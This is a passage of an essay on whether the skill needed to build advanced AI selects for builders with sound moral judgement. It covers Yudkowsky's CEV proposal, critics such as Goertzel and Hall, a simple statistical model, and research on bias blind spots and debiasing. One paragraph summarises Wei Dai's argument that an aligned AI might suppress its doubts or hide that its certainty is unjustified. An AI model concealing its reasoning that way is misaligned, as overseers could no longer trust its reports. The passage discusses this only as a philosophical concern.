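### Careless people and "ordinary shmucks"

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), the proposal described earlier, contained two ideas about programmers that seem to pull in opposite directions.

One argument is that people who are careless about AI morality will mostly fail at the engineering too. Yudkowsky expected a careless programmer to produce something like the tiny smiley faces described earlier, which nobody wanted. He thought it unlikely that such a programmer would build the kind of AI common in science fiction, which carries out a foolish moral instruction perfectly. In the story *With Folded Hands*, for example, robots protect people from all pain and danger, and take away their freedom in the process. To build such robots, someone would have to solve extremely deep technical problems without ever thinking about what people value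 besides safety.

This gives little comfort, since everyone dies in the second case. The argument rules out competent villains and competent fools but leaves the incompetent ones, and he thought there were plenty of them and that faster computers kept making their task easier. Good intentions wouldn't help either. When people asked what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI, he replied that he would worry about terrorists once he had finished worrying about brilliant, well-intentioned young researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital. The researchers' result would be just as bad, and they were far more likely to get there first.

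The other idea is that even programmers who solve everything have no special moral authority. Yudkowsky calls them "ordinary shmucks" who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He complained that people kept bringing him a short list of great moral principles to program into an AI without asking what would happen if the list was wrong. He said that if he himself wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong.

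The two ideas are compatible if technical skill filters out carelessness without supplying good values. Yudkowsky comes close to this in a thought experiment. He imagines that the al-Qaeda programmers are brilliant enough to solve the technical problems and have studied evolutionary psychology, decision theory and many other sciences, but still want to destroy Israel and the United States and subordinate women to men. So he sees no contradiction in someone having both a deep technical understanding of mind and terrible moral views.

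He then supposes that these programmers also fear ruining the future of Islam through some mistake of their own. To guard against this, they ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligent AI. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice general enough to lead someone out of errors he doesn't know he is making, and if they find such advice, they should follow it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they would end up with something like CEV.

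So perhaps the difficulty of the task selects for people who know that their own values might be wrong. That would be valuable, though it is a weaker claim than saying the task selects for people whose values are right. But Yudkowsky doesn't derive even the weaker claim, and people can be very careful about their calculations without ever doubting their cause. After imagining such extraordinary terrorists, he says "perhaps we can go one step further" and imagine them with moral caution too.

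### Starting a project and finishing one

In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky says he really grasped that nobody has to pass a test before starting an AGI project during a lunch at an early AGI conference. One man at his table ran a funded AGI project inside a major corporation and had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and plenty of computing power. When Yudkowsky made a remark about evolutionary psychology, he learned that the man was a creationist who rejected evolution because of the Bible.

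Creationism is a mistake about biology, and a creationist may be kinder and more honest than an atheist. The story matters because creationism is easy to detect. If a corporation can put someone in charge of building a mind without noticing that he doesn't believe minds evolved, it probably won't notice subtler faults in his moral judgement either.

Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about people who write on the subject. *Magical Categories*, also from 2008, discusses a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, to train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky objected that the training examples would fit many different concepts, some of which would count a microscopic smiley face as a smile. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent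 machine would hardly confuse the two. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because a machine can tell two things apart and still put both in the category it was built to value.

He treated the exchange as proof that nobody needs a professional certificate to talk about AI morality. But there was nothing obviously wrong with Hibbard's morals. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines, because he feared the machines would reverse a long trend towards human equality. If Yudkowsky was right about the smiley faces, a decent and qualified person had proposed something catastrophic because of a technical error, and he would still have passed a test of character.

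Money and confidence are enough to start an AI project, but Yudkowsky thought that finishing one demanded far more than the people at these conferences had. He therefore didn't consider the creationist dangerous. He was afraid of the "mob" of researchers, who could learn from one another's partial successes and accumulate tricks that worked. Natural selection had produced human intelligence by accumulating lucky successes, and even an average engineer is far cleverer than natural selection. A community working in the same way might produce an AI with about as little precise control over the result as natural selection had.

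One reader of *Above-Average AI Scientists* argued that most innovation is gradual improvement, so fifty people of ordinary ability are worth more than one genius, even if all fifty believe every word of the Bible is literally true. He expected AGI to grow out of services like Google's search engine, which the company could keep improving without any precise theory. Another reader replied that the best mathematicians and programmers might well be fifty times as productive as the weakest.

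Later events supported the first reader's view more, at least about method. The large language models of the 2020s came from many researchers who published one improvement after another, and from companies that combined those improvements with huge amounts of data and computing power. Some of the researchers were exceptionally able, but no single person had to understand the whole, and a company could make a lot of progress by hiring the right people and buying enough chips.

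### Whether conscience comes with intelligence

Ben Goertzel, who has led several AGI projects, was an early admirer of Yudkowsky's work. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with his remark that it was the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. He later disagreed with the institute, arguing in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that nobody will work out the ethics of AGI by theory alone, and that researchers should build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, and study how they behave. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), he proposed that if teachers show an AI human values through experience as its intelligence grows, it will probably come to hold those values genuinely. He thought this proposal was more relevant to real AI than the orthogonality thesis.

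Goertzel therefore thinks intelligence and benevolence can grow together when somebody teaches them together. This is a plausible account of how children develop. It also makes the builders' character more important than in Yudkowsky's design, because an AI that learns values from daily contact with its teachers will pick up what they do as well as what they recommend.

J. Storrs Hall, another early writer on machine ethics, separated the two more sharply. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), he called it "blatantly stupid" to build superhuman sociopaths, and he later quoted the passage in a post for the Foresight Institute. In the post, he maintains that conscience is a separate module of the human mind, and that no amount of general intelligence or rationality in the rest of the mind can substitute for it. He concludes that engineers have to design a conscience for an AI deliberately, and he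 thinks they could easily give it a better one than people have.

Hall was writing about machines, but he based his claim on human beings, so it applies to engineers as well. If he is right, we can't judge a researcher's conscience by her brilliance. Peter Voss, who also worked on AGI, disagreed. His *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'* accused Hall of overlooking how much morality depends on high-level intelligence and of rejecting the possibility of deriving morality by reason. Voss can point to kind people who do harm because they haven't worked out the consequences, and Hall can point to clever people who don't mind doing harm. Morality therefore probably needs both kindness and intelligence, and more of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other.

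Hall seems to say something different in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, where he suggests that people have become better because they have become smarter, and expects AI to continue the trend. His view that conscience is largely social can reconcile the two claims. He compares conscience to language, which has an inherited structure but takes much of its content from the surrounding culture, and he says that studying conscience in a single mind would be like studying language by following Robinson Crusoe around. A society that reasons better might develop better norms over several generations and teach them to everyone, clever or not. Education and history would then improve morality, but the cleverest person in a generation would not necessarily be the most moral.

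Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has written about these questions since the 1990s. His *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) also argues that training an AI to reliably pursue what humans want, known as aligning it, may make it worse at philosophy. Nobody has shown conclusively that an AI ought to serve human wishes. If training makes the AI certain that it should, the AI may suppress any reasoning that raises doubts. It might also claim to be uncertain about ethics in general but never question its own values, or realise that its certainty is unjustified and hide this. Dai sees a similar conflict in AI that lets humans correct it, since humans are not very competent at philosophy or strategy themselves.

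More optimistic people reply that the philosophical problems can be solved later. An aligned AI might be an assistant with no philosophical views of its own to act on, and people could use it to work on the problems they had failed to solve alone. This would help if the assistant found contradictions or forgotten objections. But people would still have to judge its arguments, and as described in the previous section, it is hard to recognise a moral expert without already being one.

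Dai's argument is about the AI, but the same pressure can affect the people who train it. If an engineer's salary, friends and sense of purpose depend on believing that her company should build AI, she has reasons to avoid thinking too hard about whether it should, even if she is an excellent philosopher on every other subject.

### The selection argument step by step

No one in this debate has set out the selection argument in full. Yudkowsky supplied most of the parts, but he never drew the conclusion, and his remark about shmucks suggests that he would have rejected it. It could go like this:

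1. Anyone who builds an advanced AI must understand how minds work.
2. Nobody can understand minds that well without being a clear and honest thinker.
3. Clear and honest thinkers also judge well about right and wrong.
4. So anyone who builds an advanced AI has sound moral judgement.

The al-Qaeda programmers are a problem for step 3. They think clearly about everything except the few moral assumptions they start from, and reasoning clearly from those assumptions leads them to terrible conclusions. A defender of the argument could reply that a truly honest thinker would question the assumptions too. But then honest thinking already includes moral knowledge, which makes step 2 much harder to believe.

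Even if all the steps were right, the conclusion concerns only judgement. Someone who judges well can still act badly when it benefits them, and the builders of a powerful AI would face unusually strong moral hazard, the temptation to use it for their own ends. Yudkowsky remarks that it takes courage to refrain from taking over the world when taking over seems like a good idea.

Step 2 assumes that clear thinking in one area spreads to others. Yudkowsky relied on this when he claimed that no creationist could build an AGI today. Yet in the same post he observed that most scientists consider a colleague's religion irrelevant to research and see nothing odd in applying strict standards at work and relaxed ones at home. If scientists can apply different standards in different areas, a person might reason very well about how a network learns but badly about whether to release it.

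The argument depends most on step 1, because without it the other steps support no conclusion about builders. Step 1 is less obvious than it sounds. Anyone who builds a bridge must understand bridges, but people bred dogs and brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing about genes or yeast. Yudkowsky makes the same point about minds with his comparison to natural selection, which produced every human mind without understanding anything.

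Modern AI developers write a training procedure, which repeatedly makes small changes to billions of numbers so that the model's outputs improve on some measure. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, so researchers have to study the model to find out what they are. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be concerned. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he compared training a model to growing something rather than building it. OpenAI similarly described this work as partly an art, as quoted earlier.

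The developers know a great deal about training and something about what happens inside their models, and some of them may understand people very well. But they built systems that converse, write software and prove theorems without first having a theory of how minds work, so step 1 is false for the AI we have.

Step 1 may still hold for building an AI that is safe as well as powerful, but then it matters whether that AI comes before one that is only powerful. Yudkowsky saw this problem in 2001. He thought the intelligence needed to create AI starts far above human ability and slowly falls as computers get faster, until the most capable project can do it. But faster computers don't make it easier to work out how to make an AI Friendly.

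If building an AI takes a skill of 90 on some scale and making it Friendly takes 70, the difficulty of building one keeps out anyone who couldn't make it Friendly. But if faster computers lower the skill needed to build an AI to 60, a team with a skill of 65 can build one that it cannot make Friendly. Yudkowsky thought that building an AI was still the harder task in 2001. He expected this to reverse eventually, and thought that with vast computing power any good hacker might be able to build an AI. By his own analysis, the selection argument would no longer hold after that reversal.

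### A model with numbers

The strict argument fails, but a weaker one might hold. If skilled people tend to have slightly better moral judgement, selecting very strongly for skill could still produce builders whose judgement is mostly sound. A simple model shows how strong the tendency would have to be.

Suppose that skill at building AI and moral soundness each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Moral soundness is a single score that combines moral knowledge, moral motivation and practical wisdom. The correlation between skill and soundness is *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if one perfectly predicts the other. Each of the five project leaders is 3 standard deviations above the mean in skill, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. Soundness affects who becomes a leader only through its correlation with skill, and the leaders are independent of one another.

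Among people with that much skill, average soundness is 3*r* standard deviations above the population's mean, with a spread of √(1 − *r*²) around that average. If *r* = 0.2, the average is 0.6 and the spread is 0.98. The population's median is then 0.6 / 0.98 = 0.61 spreads below the leaders' average, so in a normal distribution about 73 per cent of the leaders would be sounder than the median person.

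| Correlation between skill and soundness | Chance that one leader is above the population's moral median | Chance that all five are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 81% |

A modest correlation is therefore quite reassuring about a single leader but not very reassuring about a group. At 0.2, it would be reasonable to bet that any one leader is above the median in character, but the odds are almost four to one that at least one of the five falls below it. Only studies of how ability and conduct are related can show which row is closest to the truth.

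The median is also a low standard, since few people would want someone of average conscience to control a technology that could harm everyone. If the standard is the top 10 per cent for moral soundness, then even with a correlation of 0.5, any given leader has about a 60 per cent chance of meeting it, and the chance that all five do is about 8 per cent.

If faster computers and shared techniques reduce the skill that a leader needs from 3 standard deviations above the mean to 1, then at a correlation of 0.5 the chance that one leader is above the median falls from 96 to 72 per cent, and the chance that all five are falls from 81 to 19 per cent. Adding competitors also lowers the chance that every leader is above the median. Yudkowsky feared that with enough computing power a project that skipped the work on Friendliness would finish first, and guessed that humanity might survive ten leading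 projects but not a hundred. With leaders at 3 standard deviations and the same correlation, the chance that all of them are above the median is about 65 per cent for ten projects and 1 per cent for a hundred.

The least realistic assumption is probably that skill alone makes someone a leader, since people who run large companies also tend to be ambitious. Suppose that ambition is unrelated to skill but has a correlation of −0.3 with moral soundness, and that the leaders are 2 standard deviations above the mean in ambition. If skill and soundness have a correlation of 0.2, skill raises the leaders' expected soundness by 0.6 standard deviations and ambition lowers it by the same amount. The chance that a leader is above the median in soundness is then back to 50 per cent. These figures are invented, and ambition might do less harm or none, but they show that a real link between skill and moral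 soundness can still leave leaders no sounder than average.

Leaders are not independent either. They hire from the same universities, read the same essays and leave one company to found another. This raises both the chance that all five are sound and the chance that all five share a fault, which none of them would be well placed to point out.

### What CEV does about fallible programmers

Yudkowsky explains the basic idea of CEV with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but not get him the diamond. A helpful friend would give him box B, and under CEV an AI would do the same kind of thing for all of humanity, on much harder questions.

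The programmers' moral views would count only as those of a few people among billions. The programmers also wouldn't have to get the procedure exactly right, because CEV is meant as a first step. The AI would work out what a wiser humanity would want, including what people would then want to replace CEV with. If people's wishes turned out to be too confused or contradictory to give an answer, the AI should stop visibly and harmlessly rather than guess.

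One correspondent, Samantha Atkins, suggested that a rare person or group might have a much better vision than the majority. Yudkowsky disliked the idea of giving wiser people more votes, because somebody would first have to decide who is wise. He said that programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the AI would be taking over the world by proxy. He preferred to ask what everyone would want if they were more like the people they wished they were.

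He also limited what the programmers could do once the process was running. They could stop it but not adjust the result to suit themselves: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the first version failed, they could try another, up to three in all. Choosing among three versions gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (one bit is a choice between two equally likely options), which he thought was tolerable.

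Yudkowsky concedes the objection that the programmers still choose the starting point. He would begin with the humans now alive and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees, which gives chimpanzees no say in that decision. He admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different reasonable definitions of what people wish might lead to different final results.

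Another correspondent, the libertarian Christian Rovner, objected that CEV might let a majority impose its will on dissenters, which he thought was wrong whatever the majority wanted. Yudkowsky answered that a collective procedure could later vote to give everyone individual control, whereas a system that began with individual control could never change its own basic rules. This is a sensible reason for caution, but someone who thinks coercion is always wrong won't accept it even temporarily. The programmers therefore make a moral choice when they choose between the two procedures.

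The programmers' judgement would matter most if humanity disappointed them. Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20 per cent of people care about being nice, and the other 80 per cent would vote for a rule allowing anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them. The programmers could switch the AI off. He suggests that they might then start again from an idealised human being with an initial push towards altruism, which would mean using their own idea of goodness after all.

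The programmers would also have to tell a terrible outcome from one that merely shocked them. Yudkowsky points out that the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800, and that interracial marriage would have repelled even most abolitionists. He therefore considers a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded, and they would have to rely on their existing judgement to recognise those qualities.

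## Experiments on whether knowing about biases protects against them

### What people miss when they look inward

In 2001 Yudkowsky suggested that trainee programmers should philosophise inside a brain scanner so that they could catch themselves rationalising. He assumed that they couldn't catch it unaided, and psychologists have found a good deal of evidence for that assumption. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings on a table. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

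Motivated reasoning, which steers people towards the conclusion they want, can be just as hard to notice. Suppose a manager who wants to launch a product receives a report that it is unsafe. She reads the methods section closely and finds two real flaws. She would have skipped that section if the report had been favourable, but she can't observe what she would have done, so when she asks herself whether she is biased, she finds only two good objections. She could learn from a psychology textbook that people often treat unwelcome evidence this way and still not notice that she had just done it herself.

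In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) named the tendency to see biases in other people more readily than in oneself. They told students who had rated themselves above average that most people overrate themselves, then asked how accurate the students' own ratings had been. Most said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior*, Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) offered an explanation for why people think they are less biased than others. We look at other people's behavior to judge whether they are biased, but to judge ourselves we search our own thoughts, where we seldom find an intention to be unfair. They also found that participants who learned how much of our thinking happens outside awareness stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers. But this is a change in what people said about themselves, and someone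 can admit to being as biased as everyone else without acting any differently.

### Clever people have the blind spot too

In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether people with greater cognitive ability are better at seeing their own biases. In the larger of their two studies, 482 undergraduates read short descriptions of well-known biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls someone's estimate towards it. The students rated how prone they were to each bias and how prone the average student was. West and colleagues also measured the students' cognitive ability and how much they enjoyed and valued careful thinking.

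The students tended to think that others were more prone to these biases than they were. Those who scored higher on the measures of ability and careful thinking had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots, but the correlations were weak. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire to measure the blind spot and found that it was largely separate from intelligence. The evidence better supports the view that intelligence makes little difference than the popular claim that clever people are blinder to their faults.

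West and colleagues also gave the students problems that reveal some of these biases, and the students who thought themselves less biased mostly did no better on them. This is evidence against the idea that clever students rated themselves as less biased because they were, though people with high cognitive ability do generally show somewhat less of most biases.

This counts against the selection argument, because a project that hires the most able people won't necessarily get people who can see their own biases. It is weaker evidence about the effect of knowledge, since the students read only a few sentences about each bias and had no training.

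### Making negotiators argue against themselves

A self-serving bias is a tendency to judge what is fair or likely in a way that favours oneself. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reviews studies of this bias, including one in which people were asked how much someone should earn for ten hours' work if a colleague had earned $25 for seven. They said about $35 when they had worked the ten hours themselves, and about $30 when the other person had.

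Babcock and colleagues tested whether they could reduce this bias in a legal dispute. They paired 98 business students and gave both members of each pair the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had thirty minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed to settle, the plaintiff would get whatever a real judge had awarded after reading the same papers. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the judge's award and could earn a reward for accuracy. The negotiation counted towards their course grades.

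After reading the case, half the pairs were also told that disputants often fail to think about the weaknesses in their own case, and were asked to list theirs.

| | Control pairs (26) | Pairs who listed weaknesses (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine control pairs and one pair who had listed weaknesses failed. With so few pairs, the true difference in failure rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 percentage points. Some students may also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see, although the grades and rewards gave them a reason to pursue their own interests instead.

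*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews earlier research in which simply telling people about the bias changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement. People who had heard about the bias expected their opponents to show it, but seemed to think they were immune. The comparison with listing weaknesses is indirect, because the 1997 experiment had no group that only heard about the bias. The successful instruction also briefly described the bias, so the experiment can't show what listing weaknesses would achieve alone.

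In another of the group's experiments, some people read the case before they knew which side they would be on. They showed no self-serving bias and settled more easily. This suggests that the bias forms during the reading, when a plaintiff takes in the facts that help plaintiffs. When the negotiation starts, an honest plaintiff can then remember her case as strong and sincerely say so.

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) found a similar difference between giving people advice and giving them a procedure in *Considering the Opposite*. Their participants held strong views on the death penalty and read studies of whether it deters murder. Telling them to be as objective as possible did not reduce their bias in judging the studies. But the bias disappeared when they had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had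 favoured the other side.

Experienced people probably need such procedures too. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of self-serving bias among seasoned negotiators of teachers' contracts and among trial lawyers. They doubt that experience alone would cure this bias, because a lawyer who keeps doing worse in court than she expected can blame the judges.

### Moral philosophers and the order of questions

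AI companies that worry about their staff's moral judgement might hire moral philosophers, who have practised moral reasoning for years. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested whether this practice protects philosophers' judgements from irrelevant influences.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities a set of moral dilemmas that included the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem described earlier. People who consider the push first tend to condemn it and then judge the switch almost as harshly, whereas people who consider the switch first usually accept it but still condemn the push. The order is morally irrelevant, yet it affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

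The philosophers also seemed to adjust their principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why the push is worse than the switch. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen the switch first, but only 46 per cent if they had seen the push first. When the order of a second pair of dilemmas worked in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers mostly use their skill here to find principles that justify judgements they have already made for other reasons.

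That would be a case of philosophers using their expertise to rationalise, but the finding about principles has not held up well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, repeated the work with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. Among the philosophers, 59 per cent endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch first and 62 per cent after seeing it second, a difference that chance could easily produce. The new questionnaire differed from the old one in several ways, and too few philosophers took a version close to the original for a fair comparison. It is therefore still unclear whether philosophers fit their principles to their verdicts.

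The effect on their verdicts did replicate. Among all the participants who compared the push with the switch, 24 per cent rated the two acts as equally good or bad if they saw the switch first, and 45 per cent if they saw it second. Philosophers shifted about as much as other academics, and the study was big enough to detect quite a small difference between the groups. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two acts equally rose from 26 to 56 per cent (these figures include a version with a trapdoor instead of a push). The other philosophers shifted less, but there were only 99 specialists and the difference may be due to chance.

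Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800. Another version of the problem described the first programme's result as 600 people dying instead of 200 being saved. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the wording was about people being saved, compared with 79 per cent when it was about people dying. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 per cent.

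The wording affected experts who know the problem just as much, even though they presumably know that the numbers are exact. This suggests that the effect doesn't arise only because some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the wording relevant.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and to imagine other ways of describing each case. These participants also had to wait fifteen seconds before answering, and typically took about twice as long as the others. The order and wording of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, considered themselves experts on it, or had a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected. This surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman. They still expect that people with enough expertise would resist these effects, but they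 could not find a level of expertise at which this happened.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann on the philosophy website Daily Nous, describes a later study in which they tested five biases. Moral philosophers were not immune, but by a weaker criterion they showed bias in fewer of the scenarios than laypeople did. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen argues that these experiments don't discredit the standard methods of ethics, partly because expertise with thought experiments depends on how one considers the scenarios. A philosopher writing a paper may compare dozens of cases over several months and then face hostile referees, while someone answering a questionnaire does none of this.

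So ethicists may reach better conclusions in their published work than in their first reactions. But a company that asks its resident philosopher a question in a meeting may get something closer to a first reaction, and nobody there will know whether she would have answered differently if the cases had come up in another order.

### Knowledge as ammunition

Knowing about biases might even do harm, as Yudkowsky argued in his 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. He had told his mother that experts who say they are 99 per cent sure are right only about 70 per cent of the time, then hastily added that she should apply this scepticism to herself as well as to people she disagreed with. She replied that it was great and she would use it all the time.

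Yudkowsky argued that someone who has learned a list of biases can find one in any argument. If she looks for them only in arguments she dislikes, each new bias she learns about makes it easier for her to keep her opinions. He relied partly on Charles Taber and Milton Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), a study in which American students judged arguments about gun control and affirmative action more favourably when they agreed with them. The tendency was strongest among the students who knew most about politics. But knowing about politics is different from knowing about biases, and his evidence on the effects of knowing about biases came mostly from people he had met. The negotiators who expected bias only from their opponents are probably better evidence for his view.

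The best-known evidence that skill can make bias worse comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), by Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues. They divided 1,111 American adults into groups and showed some of them a table of invented results from a skin cream test. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, because 75 per cent of the patients who used it improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't. Many people conclude that it works, because 223 is the biggest number. As expected, people who were good with numbers reached the right answer more often.

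Other participants saw the same figures in a table about crime in cities with and without bans on carrying concealed handguns. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics. The advantage was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues suggested that people accept a first impression they like, and that those able to check it do so mainly when they dislike it.

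Later studies have weakened this result considerably. In *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) fixed their analysis in advance and used a large sample. They again found that people favoured the answer that suited their politics, but numeracy made no difference in some comparisons and mattered only at the highest levels in others. They concluded that the evidence for motivated numeracy was weaker than people had thought. In *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no link between the two in a large sample designed to represent the American public.

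The finding that people misread figures they dislike has held up, although some of the misreading may reflect honest doubt. Someone who has read a lot about gun control may reasonably distrust a surprising table. The claim that numerate people are more prone to this misreading is now doubtful, but numeracy didn't protect people from political bias in these studies either. An engineer who reads graphs for a living may be no better than her neighbours at reading one that is bad news for her company.

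### Kahneman on his own thinking

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman probably knew as much about biases as anyone. Near the end of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he writes that his intuitive thinking is as prone to overconfidence and over-optimistic planning as it was before he studied them. He says he has become better at recognising situations where mistakes are likely, and much better at noticing other people's mistakes than his own.

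Kahneman tells a story from the 1970s, when he led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. The members privately estimated how long they still needed, and their answers centred on about two years. Kahneman then asked an expert in the group how long similar teams had taken. The expert, whose own estimate had matched everyone else's, realised that about 40 per cent of such teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

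Kahneman's assessment of himself is one man's introspection, which his own field gives us reason to distrust. But outsiders could check another of his mistakes. In the same book, he told readers they had no choice but to believe a group of priming experiments, in which subtle cues such as words about old age supposedly changed how people behaved. Many of these results later failed to replicate, and in 2017 Kahneman admitted that he had trusted studies with too few participants. He pointed out the irony that his first paper with Amos Tversky had been about researchers who place too much faith in small samples.

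### Training that worked

Training people out of biases has sometimes worked. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues gave people a single training session, using either a computer game or an instructional video. Players made judgements during the game, found out how biased their answers had been, and practised avoiding the same mistake. The video explained the biases and how to reduce them. One of the two experiments covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes) and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. The other covered three more biases, including anchoring.

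The game reduced the biases by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent two months or more later. The video reduced them by about 19 per cent at both times. Participants also improved on kinds of problem that the training hadn't used. These are considerable effects for one session, and they are strong evidence that at least some people can learn to be less biased.

People often do well on a test that comes with a course, then forget what it taught once they are at work. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge therefore tested whether training helped on a task where nobody had mentioned bias. They gave similar training to 290 graduate students in professional programmes. As part of their ordinary coursework, the students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the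 space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after managers had misjudged the risk of a cold launch. Because of the timetable, some solved the case before the training and others after it. Those who had already been trained were less likely to choose the inferior solution, the one that confirmed the hypothesis the case made attractive. Their written answers suggested that their search for evidence had been less one-sided.

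The timetable was not a proper random assignment, but it seems unlikely to have put the more careful students in the earlier sessions. A bigger problem is that the students had nothing to gain from the wrong answer, while the managers of a real launch have schedules and careers to protect. These studies don't show whether an afternoon's training would still help someone whose bonus depends on launching, a position closer to that of people who run AI companies.

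### Other people's problems

People may also have good judgement but fail to apply it to their own problems. Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross (2014) call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who gave others wise advice but managed his own life badly. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, they asked people in long-term relationships to imagine either that their own partner had been unfaithful or that a close friend's partner had. Participants then wrote about how things might develop. Grossmann and Kross scored the answers for wise reasoning, such as admitting the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's points of view and looking for a compromise.

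Over three experiments with 693 participants, people reasoned more wisely about a friend's conflict than about their own. The difference disappeared when they thought about their own conflict as if it were happening to someone else. In one experiment, people aged 60 to 80 were no wiser about their own conflicts than people aged 20 to 40. This is a small piece of evidence against Aristotle's view that practical wisdom comes with experience, at least for this sort of conflict.

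The participants were writing about imaginary betrayals, and someone who reasons wisely on paper may still act unwisely in a real conflict. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to keep a diary for four weeks in either the first or the third person. Those who wrote about themselves as "he" or "she" became better at reasoning about conflicts in their own lives than those who wrote "I".

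These results come close to what the manager with the unsafe product needs. She might see at once what a rival company should do with the same report. She could imagine that the report was about the rival's product and check whether the two flaws still looked so serious.

### Description, practice and procedure

Descriptions of bias can help. The video that Morewedge and colleagues used was largely description, and it worked, probably because it taught people what to do about a bias, whereas the negotiators in the earlier research learned only that the bias existed. Most education about the mind is closer to what the negotiators got. A cognitive science student learns what anchoring is and how psychologists discovered it, but she can pass the exam without ever correcting one of her own estimates.

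Ethicists have been discussing trolley problems since the 1960s, so practice isn't enough by itself either. The computer game may have helped because it gave players feedback. Its problems had right answers or a clear standard of consistency, so players could learn when they had made a mistake. Nobody can give a philosopher that kind of feedback on whether it is wrong to push the man, for the same reason that moral experts are hard to recognise. Someone could show her that her answer to the same question changed with the order of the questions. That might make her more consistent, but her answers could still be wrong.

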